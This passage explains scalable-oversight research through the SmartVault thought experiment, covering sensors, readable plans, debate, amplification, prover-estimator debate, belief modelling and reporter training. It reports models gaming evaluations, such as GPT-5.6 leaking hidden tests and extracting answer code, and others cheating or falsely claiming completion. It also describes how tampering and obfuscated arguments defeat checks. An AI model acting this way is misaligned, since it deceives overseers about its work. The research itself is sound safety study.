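A current example is METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in Transformer, describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

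On some tasks, the model raised its score without doing the work. In its intermediate submissions for one task, it included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

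The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. Discarding them instead left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

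The test score plays the same role here as the vault's camera. Someone who accepted every passing score would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times longer than someone who checked how the model passed. Developers who trained a model to maximise the uncorrected score would reward successful cheating, just as the planner rewards a tampered video.

Unlike the SmartVault case, METR's involved a finished model, and no planner had searched thousands of predicted test results for the best one. The model's actions were also much easier to examine than a SmartVault plan. METR could read the model's written reasoning and recognise the exploits. The case shows that a capable model will sometimes get a good score by exploiting the test, but it is little evidence of how often a planner would do so.

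METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It also said that a future model with much less visible misconduct could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

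### Is checking easier than doing?

These cases bear on a wider disagreement about whether people can safely delegate work they couldn't do themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including AI safety research. If so, people can hand much of that research to AI systems and concentrate on judging the results.

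Some of Leike's examples come from mathematics. Computer scientists use *NP* for a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most of them believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Sudoku is a familiar example of a puzzle that is harder to solve than to check. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a website like Instagram takes a team years to build, but anyone can quickly check that it works. Leike also mentions sports, where spectators who could never play at that level can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which buyers can compare without knowing how to make one.

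His evidence from academic research is more precise. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews might take 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, though even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the committees were right, because both can miss the same flaw.

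Leike also gives counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. The SmartVault's owner is like these buyers because the only evidence available is how the result looks.

One reply is that the mathematical examples can't show that checking is easy in general, because NP problems are by definition those whose solutions are easy to check. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but someone who receives only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

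Defenders of delegation can answer that the person who made the number should also hand over the two primes and, more generally, that a judge can reject any work that comes without evidence the judge can follow. This works when such evidence exists. In the SmartVault, however, rejecting work without it could rule out the unfamiliar defences that the search was supposed to find.

Another reply is that confirming a flaw is different from showing that there are none. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it yourself. But to approve a plan, the owner needs to know that nothing in it tampers with the camera. One confirmed problem is enough to reject a plan, but fixing every problem on a list doesn't show that the list was complete.

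In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. His best guess is that Christiano thinks they are, and he expects that his own views would mostly match Christiano's if he thought so too. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing "easier" with "easy". Noticing that a refrigerator is badly designed is easier than designing a better one, but a buyer can still miss a fault that will start a fire in ten years. Catching many of the faults is good enough for ordinary purchases, but missing even one may be unacceptable in a system that could do irreversible damage.

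The strongest objection to relying on checks in the SmartVault is that the planner may search through many plans for one that will be approved. A reviewer who catches 99% of bad plans will probably stop a single bad one, but if a planner tries 1,000 bad plans, about 10 will pass, and a planner that looks for approval may choose one of them. Researchers can't usually try thousands of versions of a conference paper on the same reviewers, so the success of ordinary peer review is weak evidence that checks will work here.

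Leike accepts much of this. He warns that deliberately misleading work may be far harder to evaluate than ordinary work, and gives the example of training code that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training. He also leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers suspect that a program is dangerous, they can't run it to find out, and writing a new one may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

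The SmartVault's owner has the same difficulty. A jeweller could examine the diamond itself, but only after the vault had carried out the plan.

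## Giving the judge more evidence or help

### More sensors

An owner who no longer trusts one camera would probably add a second camera first, then a scale under the pedestal and an alarm on the door. The predictor has to forecast all the readings, and the judge approves a plan only if they all look right. If a plan plays old footage to one camera but leaves the scale at zero, the judge sees the contradiction.

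Adding sensors can make the judge much harder to fool if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a plan that loses the diamond has a 5% chance of fooling any one sensor. With three independent sensors, the chance of fooling all of them is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three send their readings through the same computer, and 1% of such plans corrupt it, the chance rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times higher. A fourth sensor on the same computer would hardly change it.

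Rare failures also matter more when a planner searches through more plans. In the earlier example, ten of the 100,000 plans tampered with the camera. If each new sensor exposes 90% of the remaining tampering plans, a second sensor leaves one and a third probably leaves none. But a planner that searches 10 million plans starts with about 1,000 tampering plans, and about ten of them get past all three sensors. On these figures, the owner needs only one more sensor for every tenfold increase in search. Adding sensors stops helping, though, if a single trick can defeat them all.

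Extra sensors can give an advantage to a plan that fakes the readings. Suppose the vault has ten sensors, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm during the night. A plan that protects the diamond will produce ten clean readings only 82% of the time. A plan that takes over the shared computer and writes all ten readings itself can produce them every time, so a judge who insists on clean readings will rate it higher.

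Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras that watch one another, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, the approach may fail when systems become sophisticated enough, and even if it works, its success depends on facts about particular systems, while ARC wants methods that hold in the worst case. Second, even while the sensors are working, an owner who has to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in a dangerous and unstable position, because the planner is still selecting for plans that look good and the owner still lacks the information that would expose the bad ones.

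Disagreement between sensors reveals partial tampering, but after complete tampering the sensors all agree, just as they do when a plan succeeds. To tell these two cases apart, the owner could keep one check outside the system, for instance by sending a jeweller to inspect the diamond on randomly chosen mornings and never giving the results to the planner or the judge. If the jeweller finds glass while every sensor reports a diamond, the sensors have failed. This check comes only after a plan has run, and it loses its value if developers later train on the jeweller's findings, because the planner will then favour plans that pass that check too.

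### Plans that a human can follow

The owner could instead limit which plans the planner may choose. Let $H$ be the set of action sequences that a reviewer can follow from start to finish and has found free of tampering. The vault then carries out

$$a_H^*=\arg\max_{a\in H}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(o_{\text{future}})\mid o_{\text{past}},a\,\big].$$

The judge still rates the video but no longer needs it to reveal tampering, because the reviewer has read the plan. To follow a plan, a reviewer has to understand each step and be able to say what the whole sequence will do, since all three steps in the overloaded fuse example were ordinary.

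The drawback is that the best plans may lie outside $H$. In the example with 100,000 plans, 200 protect the diamond. If one plan in 1,000 is readable, and readable plans are no better or worse than the rest, the planner has 100 to choose from and only an 18% chance that any of them protects the diamond. Readable plans may be better than average, though, because people have been designing vaults for a long time and the readable plans probably include their best work. The restriction might do almost no harm against burglars with ordinary tools, but it would do the most harm against the sophisticated thieves who were the reason for building a SmartVault.

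Christiano and colleagues worry that such restraint won't last, because even if one owner accepts worse performance, others may not. The incentive to use unreadable plans could be larger than the real difference in performance, because buyers compare what they can see. Suppose a restricted vault keeps the diamond on 90% of dangerous nights, and its camera shows a diamond on the same 90%. An unrestricted vault keeps the diamond on 70%, but its camera shows one on 99%. A buyer who compares the recordings will pay more for the unrestricted vault, even though it loses the diamond more often.

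When a restricted planner isn't good enough, the failure is usually visible, because the working camera shows the thief walking out. A reviewer who wrongly believes they understand a plan is a bigger danger. To detect this, the owner can ask reviewers to write down what they expect a plan to do before anyone runs it or shows them the predicted video. If their forecasts are often wrong for plans they have approved, they are approving plans they can't follow. If the forecasts gradually became less accurate, that would also show that commercial pressure was loosening the standard for a readable plan.

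### Correcting the rating for what the judge believed

Developers can also change how they interpret the ratings, without changing the plans or sensors. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Standard training would treat their approval as a reward for holding the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating it as a reward for grasping the ball, because that is what the people believed they saw.

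The 2024 analysis of judges with partial views gave the judge a probability for every possible sequence of states, which no real person has. Lang and Forré replace this with a list of *features*, such as "the diamond is safe" or "the room is damaged". Let $\lambda_i(s)$ be how far feature $i$ is really present in a sequence $s$, $\varepsilon_i(o)$ how far the judge believes it is present after seeing observations $o$, and $r_i$ the value the judge places on it. The true value and the judge's rating are then

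$$G(s)=\sum_i \lambda_i(s)\,r_i,\qquad \hat G(o)=\sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\,r_i.$$

Developers collect the ratings $\hat G(o)$. If they also know the beliefs $\varepsilon$, they can solve for the values $r_i$ and put them into the first equation. Suppose the SmartVault's owner rates three videos:

| What the video shows | What the owner believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond in a tidy room | Diamond safe | 10 |
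| A diamond in a damaged room | Diamond safe, room damaged | 7 |
| A picture slipping off the lens, then an empty pedestal | Camera tampered with | −8 |

The values must be 10 for a safe diamond, −3 for a damaged room and −8 for tampering. Suppose a new plan steals the diamond behind a picture that stays in place. The owner believes the diamond is safe and rates the video 10. Developers who know that tampering is the only feature present can correct the rating to −8.

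Without the third video, the ratings would contain no information about the value of tampering, so +8 would fit them as well as −8. Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security weakness in one of them, so the ratings are compatible with a value function that rewards security weaknesses. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator notices the weakness, rules out such a value function, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier piece.

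In general, let $\mathcal E$ be the operation that turns feature values into ratings, $\Lambda$ the operation that turns them into true values, and $\mathcal V$ the set of feature values that developers consider possible. The ambiguity that remains after any number of ratings is

$$\Lambda(\ker\mathcal E\cap\mathcal V).$$

These are the changes in true value that come from changing the feature values without altering any rating. If the only such change is zero, the belief model is *complete* and the ratings determine the true values. This is guaranteed if developers can write the real features of every possible sequence as a weighted sum of the judge's beliefs about observations:

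$$\lambda(s)=\sum_o Z_{so}\,\varepsilon(o).$$

The judge doesn't have to catch every case of tampering, but if developers know nothing else about the judge's values, the judge must have recognised tampering in at least one video. Outside knowledge can make up for missing judgments. In another example, three ratings determine the values a child places on four features of a story, because developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

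Completeness may be the easier condition to meet. To correct the rating of a new plan, developers also need $\lambda$, which includes whether the plan tampers with the camera. If they knew that, they could reject a plan that tampers without correcting its rating.

Lang and Forré suggest getting $\lambda$ from the internal activations of a very capable AI model that reads the whole sequence. They rely on evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of such activations. Nobody would have to identify the combinations, as long as they exist. Activations from a second model would stand in for the judge's beliefs. The second model could be the first one given only the observations, the first one told to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. Developers would use the human ratings to fit values to the second model's activations, then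 apply those values to the first model's.

The substitute features must be able to represent every pair of true values and ratings that the judge's real beliefs allow, but they don't have to match the judge's own features. The substitute model must also be complete. Lang and Forré call imitating the judge's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. They ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether any existing model meets these conditions.

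A mistake about the judge's beliefs can reverse the correction. Suppose the owner never notices the picture slipping in the third video and gives it a 10, but developers assume the owner saw it. They will calculate a value of +10 for tampering. A positive value for tampering is an obvious warning when features have names, and developers can ask the owner about it, but the error is much harder to see when the features are thousands of unnamed activations. Testing whether the fitted values predict further ratings won't reveal an ambiguity either, because value functions that differ only in this way predict identical ratings.

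### Iterated amplification and debate

If people can't check a plan by themselves, AI helpers might break it into parts that people can check. For example, the question might be whether the real diamond will be on the pedestal at dawn if the vault carries out a plan with 400 commands.

In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the owner hands parts of the question to AI helpers. One helper might describe the state of the vault after command 200, including which doors are locked, where the camera points and how much current each circuit carries. The question then splits into two smaller ones, whether the first 200 commands produce this state and whether the last 200, starting from it, keep the diamond safe. Other helpers split these questions in the same way. After nine rounds, each question concerns a single command, and a person can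 check the answer. The owner then combines the answers. The method is called iterated because developers train a new helper to produce the combined answer directly, then use it on harder questions.

This is better than approving commands one at a time because it includes descriptions of the vault between steps. In the fuse example, a description that puts the lock and an 18-amp heating load on the same circuit would reveal a danger that was not visible in the three approved commands.

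*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, requires the owner to check much less. One AI system argues that the diamond will be safe, and another tries to show that it won't. The first makes the same split at command 200, and the second chooses the half in which it expects to find a flaw. After nine such choices, they might be arguing over whether an 18-amp load will blow a 16-amp fuse. The owner can settle this one question by looking at the fuse's specifications, without reading the rest of the plan, whereas amplification would need answers to about 400 small questions.

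*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original mathematical analysis showed that a judge with limited computing power can correctly settle much more complex problems by watching two powerful systems debate. The proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent could always find a flaw if there was one.

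### Arguments with no findable flaw

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them by turning an easy question into hard ones. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

In their example, two debaters argue about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find the two factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which, so it will probably choose an interval whose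 claim is true. The dishonest debater then divides that interval in the same way.

Something similar could happen with the SmartVault. One debater defends a plan by claiming, for each of 1,000 pieces of software, that it has no fault that would let the plan alter the picture. The other debater has good general evidence that the picture will be false, but can't find the faulty software. If it challenges a claim at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one. The owner can't side with the challenger whenever it insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about every sound argument.

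An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate* (2024), avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but the debate can no longer go straight to one disputed detail. For a plan with billions of commands, writing out the complete argument could be as impractical as documenting every command.

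### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different division of labour. A *prover* makes claims and breaks them down. An *estimator* only says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

The prover begins by answering the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the plan is safe. The prover then says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and offers a few subclaims that together support its answer. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round, which begins with the prover's verdict on the estimator's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

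The prover earns a small reward at the start if its answer fits the estimator's first probability. Apart from a multiplier for the stakes, its reward in each later round is

$$s\,(m-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion. The protocol draws a set of true and false answers from the estimator's new probabilities, and $m$ is 1 if the claim follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. The prover chooses $s=1$ for "too low", $s=-1$ for "too high" or $s=0$ for "about right". In the last round, the human's judgement replaces $m$. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

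Suppose a prover defends an unsafe plan with five claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can find the false one. The estimator can still state that one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. It then gives each claim an 80% probability of being true and gives zero probability to all five being true, which is consistent with its view that the plan is unsafe. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimator's figure is only 20 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round will be about 4 points. The prover therefore gains very little, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

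A dishonest estimator could try to use the same tactic against a safe plan. Suppose a vault has five working locks, but the plan protects the diamond only if all five hold. The estimator can predict that one lock will fail, without saying which, and give each an 80% chance of holding. An honest prover then has no large error to expose. If the plan needs only three locks to hold, the estimator has to predict that at least three will fail, so the average chance it gives each lock can be no higher than 40%. The prover can then pick a lock whose estimate is at least 60 points too low.

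Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. The vault that needs all five locks has $\rho=5$, and the vault that needs any three has $\rho=5/3$. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For four rounds, that is 625 debates for the first vault and about 8 for the second.

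Stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. An honest estimator still wins on average against an unstable argument for a bad plan. But the prover also loses when arguing for some good plans, because it can't find a stable argument for them. Conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in much of science and law, are often stable. Mathematical proofs usually aren't, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks formal proofs.

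The claim that a plan doesn't tamper with the camera looks more like a proof. If the prover divides the plan into five parts, it has to show that none of them interferes with the picture, because a single part that does would make the claim false. A prover could do better with a plan that tolerates some failures, such as one that runs several separately wired cameras and needs any three of them to work. But the owner would then depend on independent sensors again.

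The guarantees have other conditions:

- The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim it may have to defend, and people have to judge the final claims correctly.
- The estimator needs more computation than the prover. The bound on the extra amount includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.
- Training has to reach the equilibrium described in the theorem, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it.

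Even then, the result holds only on average. The prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but any particular debate can still end with the wrong side ahead. The July 2026 version corrects the theorem by fixing an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

One advantage is that some failures would be measurable. If training doesn't produce a prover that makes true claims with stable arguments, its average reward falls below a known threshold. Errors by human judges would be harder to detect, since the reward depends on their judgments. The open problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include systematic human mistakes and information that debaters might hide in their subclaims.

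### Whether the help improves judgement

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both judge and debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs on standard datasets. For human judges, Lang and Forré cite supporting results on reading-comprehension questions. They also cite a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which critiques written by an AI model helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. However, they cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, who found that language models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and computer programs.

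These results are only a rough guide to the SmartVault. Debaters in a reading-comprehension test can quote the passage that settles the answer, but the vault's owner has no such passage to consult when a plan relies on an unfamiliar mechanism.

Help can also raise average accuracy while making the most dangerous mistakes more common. Suppose an owner judges 100 plans, 90 of them safe and 10 that tamper with the camera. Without help, the owner judges 70 of the safe plans and 7 of the tampering plans correctly, which is 77% accuracy. With a persuasive helper, the owner judges 88 safe plans and 4 tampering plans correctly. Accuracy rises to 92%, but the owner approves six tampering plans instead of three. A planner that searches for plans the owner will approve would make this worse by looking for more like those six. Tests of AI help should therefore report wrong approvals separately and include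 plans that a planner selected because the assisted judge rated them highly.

### When training is cheaper than teaching

Christiano and colleagues have an objection that applies even if the helpers are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The predictor gets its knowledge through *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors. People learn by considering arguments, running experiments and changing their beliefs in ways they understand, which the ARC report loosely calls doing science. AI helpers can speed up human learning a great deal, but there is no particular reason why the two processes should produce the same knowledge with the same resources.

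They illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version of it might cost much less than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists could end up with networks that predict living systems extremely well, while understanding little about the networks except that their predictions are good.

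In the SmartVault, the predictor might learn that certain electrical conditions corrupt the camera's memory, through a physical effect that no person knows about. A plan could create those conditions with commands that look harmless. The helpers might also discover the effect with enough time and computing power. But ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, because developers may otherwise choose the unsafe one. With those limited resources, the helpers may not find the effect, and then every check they can explain to the owner will find nothing wrong. People who label training data with this help would miss the tampering too.

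Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. By ARC's standards that is enough to reject the method, but an owner choosing between real systems would want to know how likely it is. The owner needs only the part of the predictor's knowledge that is relevant to the diamond and the camera, which might take far less work to explain than all of it. Helpers could also flag any command whose purpose they can't explain. But rejecting every such command would again limit the AI to plans that people can follow.

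Researchers could also study the trained predictor instead of rediscovering its knowledge from nature. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world. People might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out the rules themselves, but with the code they might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this a solution, because nobody has described how people would recognise the correct match.

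### Safety research that people can't evaluate

A similar difficulty affects plans to have AI systems do the research meant to make their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of the AI systems is trying to sabotage it. The paper lists all four authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving, who helped create both the original debate proposal and the prover-estimator version.

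Bowkis and colleagues examine a programme in which one generation of AI agents gathers evidence about whether the next is *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the next generation, which then helps to assess its successor. Much of this work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one.

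Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes of kinds that people aren't used to looking for. For very advanced systems, a correct safety argument might depend on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer who can't follow such an argument can't tell whether it is correct.

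Current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic test with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They consider many such errors relatively easy to catch at present, so these figures are not evidence that the behaviour already escapes review.

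Reviewers can reach a wrong conclusion from correct papers if they combine the results badly. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption, and the last nine add nothing to the first, it falls only to 33%. AI agents that share training data and parameters are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers faster than people can trace the connections between them.

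Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate and amplification methods handle this poorly because those methods were designed for parts that fit together by simple logic. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can at least represent how the claims in one round depend on each other, but the resources it needs grow too fast for it to handle hundreds of papers. Breaking up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

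Software can verify a formal proof even if no person has read it or could follow it. But this works only for formally stated claims, and nobody knows how to state formally that a model will behave honestly after its release.

In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgements. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea that was abandoned after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

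Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, or on finished research that the AI systems haven't seen. Both tests need someone who already knows the right answer, so neither can directly measure how well a method works on arguments that no human can follow.

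## Training the predictor to answer questions

The owner's AI helpers may work hard to rediscover something the predictor already uses in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train the system to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The owner could then reject any plan for which the answer is no, without finding out how the tampering works.

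### What the predictor knows

Suppose a thief hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and three hours later the picture tears. A predictor can forecast the tear if it represents the picture, but not if it represents only the camera and the pedestal. If a predictor gets many such details right, the simplest explanation is that it represents the tampering.

This argument is weaker when the fake picture is perfect. A predictor that missed the theft would also predict a steady image of a diamond, so one correct prediction can't show whether the predictor accounted for the theft. Predictions about related plans would be better evidence, for instance if the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal when the same thief forgets the picture.

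Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They instead list signs that, taken together, would convince them that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- The question is about a definite thing in the world, and the two answers are very different.
- The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people can tell what happened.
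- The thing matters to the model's prediction. Some feature of the model's calculation reliably tracks it, and that feature helps to make the prediction accurate.
- In the case at hand, the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would in a world where the answer it gave was the better one.

The case of the stolen diamond could meet all of these conditions. The predictor might have an internal quantity that rises whenever something covers the lens, and its forecasts might get much worse without that quantity. If it forecasts a tear in the covering but answers that nothing covers the lens, its answer is less accurate than its internal information allows.

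ARC doesn't claim that all knowledge has to meet these conditions, and nobody knows how to test them in an arbitrary network, so people have to judge each case. Human judgment is a weak basis for certifying a finished system, but ARC uses the conditions only to decide whether a proposed method has failed, and it argues that the failures found so far are not borderline. ARC also limits itself to *narrow elicitation*, getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

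### Attaching a reporter

The first method to try treats the predictor as having two stages. The first works out what is going on, and the second turns the result into a video. Developers add a reporter that reads the output of the first stage. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state and $q$ is a question, the reporter gives an answer $r_\phi(q,z)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training chooses these numbers to make the answers match human labels $y_i$ as closely as possible:

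$$\min_\phi\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(r_\phi(q_i,z_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Besides keeping the extra training cost small, the system with a reporter has to predict about as well as before and run about as fast.

People would often mislabel the plans that worry the owner, so ARC suggests collecting labels while a weak AI operates the vault instead. People can then work out everything that happened from the video and the action sequence. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that people always notice. The reporter's training data therefore includes cases in which the camera shows a diamond but the right answer is no.

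Developers then ask the reporter about plans that people can't follow, and hope that it keeps answering honestly. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It might happen because the predictor has already had to work out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person labeling the cases also reasons with a Bayes net, but with different variables from the predictor's. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is what occupies that point.

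A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. In this example, it finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks which of the human's categories they fall into. Let $x$ stand for the predictor's unseen variables, $f(x)$ for this conversion and $\hat o_{\text{future}}$ for the predicted video. The translator's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is

$$r_{\text{DT}}=P_{\text{predictor}}\big(f(x)=\text{in the room}\mid o_{\text{past}},a,\hat o_{\text{future}}\big).$$

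A *human simulator* takes only the past video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them, using the human's variable $h$ and the human's probabilities:

$$r_{\text{HS}}=P_{\text{human}}\big(h=\text{in the room}\mid o_{\text{past}},a,\hat o_{\text{future}}\big).$$

Consider a complicated plan with a clean predicted video, and suppose that a safe diamond always produces a clean video. On the predictor's figures, the diamond has a 2% chance of surviving the plan, and a theft leaves a clean video 98% of the time. The probability that the diamond is in the room, given the clean video, is then

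$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.98}\approx 0.02.$$

The human can't read the plan and gives the diamond a 60% chance. Having rarely seen a good fake, the human also assumes that only 5% of thefts leave a clean video. The same calculation now gives

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.40\times0.05}\approx 0.97.$$

The translator gives the theft plan 0.02, and the simulator gives it 0.97. If the planner also has a plan that protects the diamond, and both reporters give that plan 0.95, the planner will choose it when guided by the translator but will choose the theft when guided by the simulator.

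The developers may be unable to tell from the training data which reporter they have. On an ordinary night, or after a clumsy attempt at tampering, the human reaches the right answer, so both reporters agree with the label. If the developers added the complicated plan to the training data with a label from someone who had only watched the video, training would favor the simulator. The label would be "yes", and the Brier penalty would be 0.98², or about 0.96, for the translator and 0.03², or 0.0009, for the simulator.

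Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the translator or the simulator, and under their worst-case standard that is enough to reject the method. Training might favor the translator because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to reason like a person from the video. But a predictor trained on scenes with people in them may already contain a good model of human reasoning, which the simulator could use. Developers can try to make the translator more likely by adding penalties on the reporter, which the next section covers.

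### When the labels contain mistakes

Suppose the developers collect 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 12 are predictable human mistakes, perhaps because the labellers always miss a substitution when the lights flicker. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels. The translator matches 9,988 if the predictor is right about what happened. Training that rewards only agreement with the labels therefore favours the simulator, even though 99.88% of the labels are correct.

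A separate test set wouldn't help if the same people labelled it, because they would make the same mistakes there. The mistakes matter because a reporter that models human judgement can predict them. If 12 tired labellers had each pressed the wrong button at random, neither reporter could have predicted the errors, and both should match 9,988 labels.

Christiano and colleagues report that some writers consider errors in the labels the core obstacle. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the best possible predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who gives them. ARC has several proposals for tolerating such errors, and is more optimistic about them than about the tie between the two reporters.

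One option is to stop training the reporter to imitate human answers. Developers would instead show a person the reporter's answer alongside an alternative, and penalise the answer only if the person is confident it is clearly worse. If nine of the 12 mistakes were guesses in unclear cases, the people who made them would no longer object to the translator's answer, leaving three mistakes. The method works less well for probabilities, because a single outcome rarely shows that 10% was a clearly worse answer than 90%. ARC's remedy is to have the predictor commit to one detailed version of events at a time and ask the reporter about that version.

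Another proposal deals with confident mistakes by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. The labeller withholds judgement when the warning seems plausible. Suppose the critic gives plausible warnings about the three remaining cases and 800 others. The developers lose 803 labels, but both reporters now match all 9,197 that remain. ARC expects the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what happened and what people will believe. In the SmartVault, though, the critic would itself have to report honestly any tampering it detects.

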